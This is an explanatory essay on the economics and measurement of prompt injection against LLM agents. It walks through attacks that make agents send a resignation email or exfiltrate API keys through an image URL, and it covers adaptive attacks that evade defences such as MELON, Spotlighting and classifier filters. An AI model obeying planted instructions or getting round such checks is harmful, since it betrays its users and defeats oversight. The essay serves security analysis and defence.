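# Can prompt injection attacks be made too expensive to be worth attempting?

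## What is prompt injection, and what does it mean to make it too expensive?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The attacker gets the model to follow instructions that neither its user nor its developer authorised, usually by hiding them in something the model processes for the user, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The name dates from 2022. The attack became a practical worry with the arrival of agents, which are LLMs that use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor. An attacker can make an agent send money or leak files, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

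Nobody has a general method that provably prevents prompt injection. Some developers therefore pursue a more modest goal, familiar from other parts of computer security, of making successful attacks so expensive that few people bother. Security researchers disagree about this goal, largely over how much it helps to make attacks harder without making them impossible.

### How an email becomes a command

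An LLM takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a likely next token, appends it and repeats. An agent is an LLM with software around it. The software starts the sequence with the developer's instructions and adds the user's request. When the model outputs a tool call, such as one to open the user's inbox, the software carries it out and appends the result to the same sequence, and the model continues from there. After the agent reads the inbox, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of emails that anyone could have sent.

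Developers use tags to mark where the user's turn begins and where a tool's output begins, and they train models to give some parts of the sequence priority over others. But the tags are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces. In June 2026, Willison summarised a study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of how well this tendency holds (*163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*). The researchers found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tags to identify its source. When they reworded their attacks to sound less like a privileged part of the sequence, without changing the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

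OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) contains a worked example of the whole process. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that clicks and types just as its user would. The attacker sends the user an email with a planted instruction to write to the user's chief executive and resign. Nothing happens at first. Later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent comes across the email in the course of that job. The email's text joins the sequence. The agent treats the planted instruction as authoritative, sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply. The attacker needed no password and no bug in the browser, only an email address. (An attacking program that OpenAI had built to probe its own product found this one, and OpenAI used it to harden the agent.)

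### Who the attacker is

The resignation email is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the agent and instead leaves text where the agent will find it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction themselves, like a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a refund that the shop never approved. In jailbreaking, the attacker is also the user, but is trying to get around the model maker's own rules, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon.

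Usage varies. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, uses "prompt injection" for all of these, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection. For agents, the indirect kind matters most, and "prompt injection" on its own usually means that kind.

This difference can make a prompt injection harder to refine than a jailbreak. A jailbreaker sees every answer and can rephrase within seconds, while someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox may get only one try and never learn why it failed. The attacker can practice by opening an account with the same product, but this risks detection on OpenAI's platform, where the company uses monitoring partly to catch people who are developing injections.

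### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. It may be the share of attempts that succeed. For example, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email injection that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that worked 50% of the time in tests with one particular user request. ASR may also be the share of test scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

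OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, reports both kinds of figure. In one test of indirect injection, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The 84% and 0.05% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts scenarios and the second counts attempts, and the attacks were of different kinds.

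ASR@k connects the two ways of counting by measuring the share of scenarios the attacker breaks at least once when allowed up to k attempts at each. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, in ten attempts and about 63% in a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a failed attack a hundred times may achieve nothing, and an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

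A static attack is a fixed injection written without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the injection after every failure. The attackers worth worrying about can adapt, so a good score against static attacks is weak evidence of safety.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks optimised to succeed against it, so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI finds such attacks through automated red teaming, in which a program searches the company's own system for weaknesses before outsiders find them. The program tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, revises it based on the response and tries again. Developers also add monitors, which are separate classifiers, models or people that watch inputs or actions and can block, flag or report them. Neither measure comes with a provable guarantee, meaning a demonstration that a stated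 class of attacks cannot succeed however much the attacker spends. Both can still make attacks too expensive to be worth attempting if they lower the chance of success enough.

### The proposal

OpenAI made the argument most plainly in its December 2025 post on Atlas. It expected that developers would probably never eliminate prompt injection completely, just as nobody has eliminated online scams, and it wrote that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". But a developer that keeps finding attacks and training against them "can make attacks increasingly difficult and costly". OpenAI thought it could stay ahead because it can inspect its own models, knows its own defences, and has a great deal of computing power. It hoped that users would eventually trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". OpenAI did not say how costly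 attacks would have to become before attackers gave up.

OpenAI has since put more weight on limiting the damage. In March 2026 it reported that the most effective real-world injections had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through lies and pretexts. It also said that filters that classify inputs as malicious or harmless usually miss well-developed injections. It compared the agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds because some callers will inevitably fool the worker. Such a cap is a system-level defence, a restriction built around the model that limits the damage even when an injection succeeds. OpenAI also continued to work on training, and published its GPT-Red results four months later.

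### The sceptics

The security technologist Bruce Schneier had been much more pessimistic the summer before. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," he wrote of prompt injection in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025). He was responding to an attack by the researcher Michael Bargury, who hid 300 words of instructions in a document, in white, size-one type, and shared it to the victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, the hidden text directed it to search the Drive for API keys (the passwords that programs use) and add them to the web address of an image. Fetching the image then delivered the keys to the attacker's server.

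Five months later, Schneier and Raghavan argued that developers can block particular techniques once they are known, but that general safeguards are "impossible with today's LLMs". They left open whether anyone could build a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel and is still immune to injection. In February 2026, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues described injection in *The Promptware Kill Chain* as only the first step of a longer attack, which lets defenders intervene at later steps too.

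None of this directly contradicts OpenAI. Schneier asks whether a system is secure, and OpenAI agrees that no agent is, if "secure" means immune to attack. But attacks on an insecure system can still get more expensive every month.

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, disputes the argument that attacks can be made too expensive to be worth attempting. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying that adversaries "will spend significant time and resources" on fooling the agent. Willison argues that this is why guardrails are not a credible solution. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the other 1%. This seems right when a single target is worth a long campaign. It applies less to an attacker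 who would be satisfied with any thousand inboxes, and who may return to ordinary phishing once prompt injection takes more effort.

Willison has since softened his position slightly. Fernando Irarrázaval ran a public challenge to extract secrets by email from an AI assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) took this as a sign that the labs' training makes attacks "much harder to pull off". He still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. In August 2026, after Anthropic announced strong test results for its coding agent, Willison wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" in predicting a security disaster for such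 agents. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and meanwhile preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database never interprets the input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that LLMs offer nothing equivalent, because inside the model there is no data and no instruction,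 "only ever 'next token'". It calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a privileged program that a less privileged outsider can trick into acting on the outsider's behalf.

David C nonetheless supports making attacks harder. He recommends techniques that mark outside text as data, and notes that attackers will probably have to refine their injections, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can evade by rewording. His main advice to developers is to limit what a fooled model can do, and he adds that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

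The agency's later advice is, if anything, stricter. In May 2026 it joined American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies in advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In August it advised organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

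### Negligible for whom?

Whether an attack is "too expensive to be worth attempting" depends on the attacker's costs and gains. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in G when it does, an attacker who is after money stops once pG falls below c. The NCSC's question about tolerable risk concerns the defender's losses. If attackers make n attempts a year and each success costs the victim L, the expected yearly loss is npL, and the defender can call the threat negligible when that loss is small enough to tolerate.

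OpenAI treats deterring attackers and protecting users as the same thing when it expects "difficult and costly" attacks to mean a materially lower risk for users. Deterrence often lowers the risk, since fewer people attempt unprofitable attacks. But the attacker's gain and the victim's loss can be very different sums. OpenAI's November 2025 explainer gives the example of a flat advertised with hidden text that makes an agent recommend it over better ones. The landlord could gain a lot, while each misled flat-hunter loses rather little. By contrast, the attacker earns nothing from the resignation email, but the victim may lose a job. Making such an attack expensive deters only people who want money, and a spiteful ex-colleague might attempt it anyway. Averages can also mislead, because npL may look tolerable across a million users even though a single success would ruin its victim.

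So a falling success rate is not enough to establish the proposal. Its proponents need to show that adaptive attackers with a budget and automated tools spend more on each success than they gain from it. That calculation has to include attackers who find one working injection and send it to a million people, since the cost of finding it is then almost nothing per target. The result must also still hold when attackers discover new techniques. For agents that can do irreversible damage, where profit may not be the motive, proponents must show either that even patient, well-funded attackers nearly always fail or that a hijacked agent can do only limited harm.

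## When does an attack stop being worth its cost?

Comparing pG with c is enough when an attacker pays the full cost of every attempt. When an attacker can send one injection to a million people, the calculation has to separate the cost of finding it from the cost of sending it, because a defence can greatly raise one without changing the other.

### The profit condition

The discovery cost, F, is what the attacker spends once to find an injection that works, counting the searches that fail. The delivery cost, c, is now only what the attacker spends to put that injection in front of each further target. Suppose the attacker reaches N targets, succeeds against each with probability p and gains V dollars per success. An average delivery brings in pV and costs c, which leaves pV − c. All N deliveries together leave N(pV − c), and the attack pays when

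N(pV − c) > F

Suppose an email campaign has a fixed cost (F) of $1,000, a cost per email (c) of $0.001, a success rate (p) of 1% and a value per success (V) of $50. Each email brings in 50 cents on average and costs a tenth of a cent, so the attacker recovers the $1,000 after about 2,000 emails and profits from the emails after that. Hardening the agent may raise F, lower p or do both, and these two changes have very different effects.

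| Discovery cost (F) | Success per email (p) | Emails needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | about 2,000 |
| $10,000 | 1% | about 20,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | about 20,400 |
| $1,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.003% | 2 million |
| $1,000 | 0.002% or less | no number is enough |

Multiplying F by ten only multiplies the break-even point by ten. Even a discovery cost of $1 million would raise it to only about 2 million emails, which is a small campaign for spam. Lowering p has a similar effect at first, but the break-even point rises steeply as pV approaches c. When p equals c/V, which is 0.002% here, or one success in 50,000 emails, each email earns back only its own cost on average, and below that rate, sending more emails increases the loss.

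The same calculation gives a cost per success of F/(Np) + c/p. At 2,000 emails, the attacker spends about $50 per success, nearly all of it on discovery. At a million emails, the cost falls to 20 cents, half of it for discovery. A discovery cost of $1,000 therefore protects a victim worth $50 from an attacker who targets only that victim, because the attacker would lose about $950 even if success were certain. It does very little to protect the same victim from a mass attack on a million addresses, which stops being worthwhile only when the chance of success per email is tiny.

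All of these numbers are less simple than they look. The probability p, for instance, covers every step between sending an injection and profiting from it, so it can be much lower than the attack success rate that researchers report for a model. An emailed injection has to get past the spam filter, reach someone whose agent reads email, make the model follow its instructions, and produce something the attacker can turn into money. If a tenth of addresses belong to people with a suitable agent, a fifth of those agents open the email, and half of those follow the injection, p is 1% even though the attack success rate against the model is 50%.

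Delivery costs vary even more. If each email needed 50 cents' worth of human work, c/V would rise to 1% and the campaign above could never recover its discovery cost. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines a related attack, in which someone plants false news rather than instructions in a feed that AI trading agents read. One post reaches every agent on the feed, so each extra victim costs nothing. The attacker could make an estimated $10 per agent by trading ahead of the orders that the story triggers. When c is zero, the threshold c/V is also zero, so any success rate above zero is profitable if enough agents read the feed.

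The $1,000 figure for F may be too high. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an attack-finding program that built its library of strategies for about $20 in API fees, on top of a coding-assistant subscription. At that price, the example campaign breaks even after 40 emails. N depends partly on how long an injection keeps working before the developer notices it.

### Why so many possible attacks never happen

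Security economists applied this kind of arithmetic to ordinary cybercrime long before agents were a concern. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out that far fewer people are harmed than we would expect if a system were only as secure as its weakest link. About 20% of people in one survey had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a year below 5%.

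They answer that the weakest-link rule describes one attacker who is set on one victim. Someone who attacks millions of strangers cannot study each of them and earns only the average return across all of them. Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1% have a bank username that it could find. An attack that needs all three opens one account in a million. If a hundred criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the proceeds. The average customer is then worth a ten-thousandth of a cent to each attacker, even if every account holds $100.

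Unlike the simple profit condition, Florêncio and Herley's version includes the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud after the attack succeeds. In the email example, a bank that blocked or reversed nine in ten fraudulent payments would cut V from $50 to $5 on average. The success rate needed to cover the cost of delivery would rise from 0.002% to 0.02%, without any change to the model.

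They also point out that a profitable attack may not happen if another one pays better. Researchers had found a way around the PIN check on European bank cards, but criminals had little reason to use it while European shops also accepted American cards that lacked the check. By the same reasoning, criminals would give up prompt injection if it paid less than phishing, even if it were still profitable. That protection would weaken if phishing became harder.

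An attacker who must work on each victim individually also has to pick out the profitable ones before doing that work. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) analyses this as a problem of diagnosis. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones. Even after decades of research on mammograms, a positive result is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. Someone who wants to hijack agents with access to large bank balances faces the same difficulty, because outsiders can rarely see what a stranger's agent is able to do.

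This work strongly supports the claim that higher costs protect ordinary people from targeted attacks, but its support for the claim about mass attacks is weaker.

The dog's-name argument depends on people being careless in different ways, so that any one trick works on few of them. But users of the same agent share a model, and wording that fools it for one user may well fool it for most. Herley himself treats mass attacks as something everyone needs to defend against.

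### What spam shows about low success rates

Spam is a good test of whether a tiny success rate ends a mass attack. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured spam's success rate by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. They ran eight of the machines that relayed those orders and changed the links in some of the outgoing emails so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the spammer's website.

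Over 26 days, Storm addressed about 348 million of these emails to potential customers of an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter. The copied site received 10,522 visits from apparently real people, 28 of whom reached the purchase page, so p was about 0.000008%, or one success in about 12 million emails. Those 28 would have spent $2,731.88 in total, so V was a little under $100.

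A million emails brought in about $8, while the going rate for sending them was a little under $80. A pharmacy that hired a spammer at that rate would have lost most of its money, and more after splitting its revenue with the affiliate programme that supplied the drugs. Kanich and colleagues calculated that delivery would have to be 20 times cheaper to make sense. Storm kept sending the emails anyway, and the researchers inferred that its operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and paying little beyond programmers' wages. They estimated revenue of around $3.5 million a year across the whole network, but warned against generalising from a single campaign with 28 sales.

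In the researchers' test accounts, the filters let about 0.007% of the pharmacy emails into Gmail inboxes and none into Hotmail ones. Willison's objection that 99% is a failing grade seems, if anything, too mild for a mass attack that costs so little to deliver. Earlier defences had also changed how spammers worked without driving them out. Spammers responded to blacklists of known senders by using networks of hijacked computers, and to content filters by varying each message and sending more.

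A developer cannot name a safe success rate without knowing what the cheapest attacker pays for delivery. The email example above stops paying at one success in 50,000, but Storm carried on at a rate about 250 times lower because its delivery costs were so small. Storm's low success rate had still priced out small operators. Its margins were probably thin, and Kanich and colleagues thought that only groups able to run the whole operation themselves could make such a campaign pay.

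### What phone exploits show about discovery costs

The market for phone exploits is better evidence that engineers can make exploits expensive to find. An exploit uses a bug to take control of a device, and a zero-day exploit uses a bug that the device's maker doesn't know about. Brokers buy zero-days and resell them, usually to government agencies and their contractors. Some publish what they will pay.

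In January 2019 the broker Zerodium raised its top offer from $1.5 million to $2 million for an iPhone exploit that needs no click from the victim. Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* described the increase as a sign that demand was growing and phones were becoming harder to break. By April 2024 a rival, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, according to 9to5Mac, so the best advertised price had more than tripled in a little over five years. ForkLog also reported the $7 million maximum, alongside $5 million for Android. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, a survey of public price lists as of early 2026, still relied on Crowdfense's 2024 programme.

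Better memory protection explains part of the increase. Many exploits corrupt a program's memory and depend on the location of particular pieces of code. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) shuffles those locations, so an exploit written for a fixed address will usually fail. Attackers have responded by chaining several bugs together, which takes more work than finding one. SecurityWeek reports that improved defences have made it increasingly difficult to attack a modern phone with a single zero-day.

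The prices are a rough guide at best. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) classes brokers' price lists as offers, not sales, including the $20 million offered by the Russian firm Operation Zero. One of the better-documented payments is the $900,000 Azimuth received for access to the iPhone in the San Bernardino case. Demand also affects prices, and 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* names Russia's war in Ukraine as one cause of the rise.

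High prices did not end the attacks. In September 2026 Apple patched a flaw in its graphics software that Meta's security team had reported to it (Kovacs, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, 2026). It was the second such zero-day of the year (Fadilpašić, *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*, 2026). A multimillion-dollar discovery cost can still limit an attack to victims who are worth that much to somebody.

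Even that effect may not last. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) describes criminals targeting ordinary people with a kind of spyware once reserved for governments. Criminal attacks made up most of the detections in the security report it covers. Developing such tools may have cost millions, but F in the profit condition is only what the present attacker pays, which can be little for a second-hand exploit.

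Finding exploits is also getting faster. In October 2026 the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a three-bug exploit chain for the Chrome browser in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), which valued the chain at $250,000. Google has fixed the bugs. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that AI is speeding up both attackers and defenders, so an exploit may take less time to find but also lose its value sooner.

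Herley cites ASLR as a defence that makes a mass attack require work on every target, because the memory layout differs from machine to machine. In the profit condition, ASLR raises c as well as F. Training a model to resist prompt injections does not have the same effect, because everybody uses the same model. It can raise F and lower p, but it adds no new work for each victim.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

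Florêncio and Herley say their model doesn't cover people who attack for revenge, curiosity or fame. It also leaves out "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for patient, well-funded groups that often work for governments. V is not a sum of money for these attackers, so the difficulty of turning access into cash doesn't protect their targets. Herley gives the example of the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours breaking into Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several devices, though they would have struggled to make money from any of this.

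Costs still matter to spies and saboteurs, because their budgets are finite. An agency with $10 million can afford ten successes at $1 million each, but only one at $10 million. Higher costs therefore reduce the number of victims, but not to zero, and the agency will spend its money on the people it most wants to reach. A vandal with no budget and only an evening to spare may give up much sooner.

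Very valuable targets create a similar problem even when the attacker wants money. With one target (N = 1), the attack pays when pV exceeds F + c. If V is $1 million and p is 1%, the expected gain is $10,000, ten times the discovery cost in the email example. Raising F tenfold would remove the profit from that attack. But an attacker with one victim in mind can choose whichever method offers the best chance of success per dollar, and Florêncio and Herley accept that the weakest-link rule applies in full in this case.

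Such attackers need to know which targets are valuable. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that targeting is profitable only if value is visible and concentrated in a few people. Wealth alone is a poor sign of value, since a billionaire's money may be hard to extract. An agent's ability to make large payments without approval would be a better sign, if the attacker could find out about it.

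Finally, attackers can miscalculate, because they have to pay for discovery before they know p and often know little about V. In Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley says that people who attack specific targets likely have little insight into what those targets are worth. Stories of easy riches can also mislead attackers. Herley notes that a network responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Newcomers who believe the stories may launch attacks that lose money, but those losses don't help the victims.

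An attacker who keeps losing money will presumably stop. An attacker who wrongly thinks an agent is too hard to fool can stay mistaken for longer, because they don't try and so don't find out. That would spare users for a while, but criminals copy attacks that make money, so one well-publicised success could bring many more attempts.

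## How is the cost of a successful attack measured?

The profit condition is in dollars, but researchers who test agents usually report how often an attack worked and how many tries the attacker had instead. Converting those figures into a cost takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make a defence look far stronger or weaker than it is.

### Attempts, queries, dollars and hours

An attempt means showing the agent one injection once. Attempts are easy to count, but the effort each one takes varies enormously. A person may spend an hour on one, while a program can make thousands overnight.

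Model queries, meaning calls to the model under attack, are a finer unit than attempts. An attempt on a chatbot takes one query, but an attempt on an agent that opens a mailbox, reads a message and writes a reply may take a dozen. A query count leaves out the attacker's own tools, such as a second model that writes the injections.

The cost of an attack can be measured in dollars if the attacker pays for each call. Dollars are the least stable unit, though, because prices change and an extra query is almost free under a flat subscription. Attackers who run models on their own hardware can count GPU-hours (hours of graphics processor use) and convert them to dollars at the rental price. Human work is the hardest to price, because an expert may find in an hour what a beginner never finds, and many hackers work for fun.

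Whatever the unit, nearly all published measurements concern the discovery cost, F, and not the delivery cost, c.

### How to read an ASR@k curve

An ASR@k curve shows how the share of scenarios the attacker breaks changes with k, the number of attempts allowed. More attempts bring many new successes where the curve is steep, but the attacker would do better to change method or target where it is flat.

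*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured such a curve. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a model a job and lets the attacker write part of what the model reads. In one, the model decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker is another model, which has up to 15 rounds and sees how the target responded to its earlier attempts. The target starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all played both roles, in 945 contests.

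| Rounds allowed | Contests won by the attacker | Share of contests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% |

Scoring only the first round would have given a success rate of 0% to 1% for each target. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. Part of the increase is due to the researchers revising their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. The targets had no real tools, so a success means a forbidden output, such as a leaked password, rather than a completed theft.

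The same data can be used to estimate the cost per success. The contests took 13,189 rounds, or about 122 for each of the 108 successes. Jain and colleagues didn't log their API charges, but they estimated that the two sides processed about 110 million tokens over 104 hours of running time, or roughly a million tokens and just under an hour per success. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, each success would have cost about $5.

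This average overstates the cost for an attacker who can choose what to attack. In a follow-up with 60 contests per target, one scenario gave a coding assistant access to a previous user's password. Opus leaked the password in 30 contests, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. In the conference-paper scenario, attacks succeeded against Gemini in 26 contests and against Opus in none.

An injection that succeeds once may not work reliably enough to be worth sending to a million people. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests, three times against each model. The replays worked 67% of the time against the original target and 12% of the time against the other two models. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, separates finding an attack from relying on it by counting a success only if all k attempts work. An injection that works half the time will almost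 certainly work at least once in ten tries, but has only a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. For the profit condition, ASR@k helps estimate F, while p depends on how often the finished injection works again.

### Why one success rate cannot predict the curve

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is now the success rate of a single attempt, also requires all scenarios to be equally hard, even if attempts are independent. The table shows three imaginary tests of 100 scenarios, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

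| How the 1% average arises | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks on 1% of attempts | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Ten scenarios break on 10% of attempts, the rest never | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One scenario breaks every time, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The formula is right only for the top row. When difficulty varies, it predicts too many broken scenarios, because many successes are in scenarios the attacker has already broken. It predicts too few when attackers learn. From the 0.3% first-round rate in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the formula predicts 4.7% after 15 rounds, less than half of what the attackers achieved.

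*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers often compare success rates from different points on the curve. One jailbreaking paper reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method got 392 tries at each request and the older one got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also submitted 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

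Estimating a separate success rate for each scenario from a limited number of tries can also understate how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, using a jailbreak that randomly alters letters in a request. From 100 tries per request, the formula predicted that the jailbreak would succeed on 77% of requests within 1,000 tries, but the measured figure was 93%. The error comes from requests for which the first 100 tries all fail. The formula gives these a success rate of zero, but if a request's true success rate is 0.5% per try, there is a 61% chance that 100 tries will all fail and less than a 1% chance that 1,000 will.

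Their solution is to assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken then shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of tries grows tenfold:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of tries already made, N is the larger number of tries being predicted for, and α describes how fast the attack improves with repetition. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000 tries and 6% after 10,000. Predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

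The formula is useful for anyone who can run only a small test, but its prediction for very large budgets follows from an assumption. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. The prediction would be wrong if a defence made some scenarios unbreakable. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between tries.

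### Why early claims of robustness failed

Many defences against prompt injection looked excellent when first published because their inventors tested them on static attacks or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) redesigned the attack for each of eight defences. They mostly used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's internal calculations to find a string of apparently meaningless tokens that pushes the model towards a chosen output.

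Zhan and colleagues tested two agents built on small open models, using 100 test cases. The best defence cut the success rate of the original attacks on one agent from 56% to 12%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents. A detector that had flagged 61% of the original injections caught 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other. However, the attacker had full access to the inner workings of both agent and defence, which someone attacking a commercial product would not have. The researchers also tested each defence alone.

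Seven months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacking twelve defences. Most of these had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. Each attacker repeatedly proposed injections, scored the defended system's responses, kept the most promising injections and revised them.

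The four kinds of attacker used different methods. The gradient attacker used GCG, which in its original form takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token string. The team considers gradient attacks unreliable against language models and used GCG against only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that the team trained further on the results of its own attacks, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample. The search attacker had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising earlier attempts and another model score them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

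| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training on attack examples | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94%, but 71% for PIGuard |
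| A secret check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defend mainly against prompt injection. The benchmarks and models varied, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

The successful attacks used fairly ordinary methods. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. The search attacker got around this by presenting the malicious action as a step needed to complete that request. Injections that read like routine office notes got past the filters, which could not have blocked them without also blocking many legitimate messages. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. An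 attacker who knew this evaded it with instructions that applied only in the first run.

MetaSecAlign's result matters most for the proposal because its developers trained it specifically to resist injections. Static attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed or weak set of attacks also failed. Training gave those classifiers meaningful protection only when developers generated new attacks against the model during training, and only against attacks of that kind.

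The base model sometimes mattered more than the defence added to it. The search attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios against an undefended GPT-5 Mini and 100% against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt to show the model which text to trust, lowered the success rate to 47% for GPT-5 Mini but only to 99% for Gemini. The Protect AI and PIGuard filters each reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

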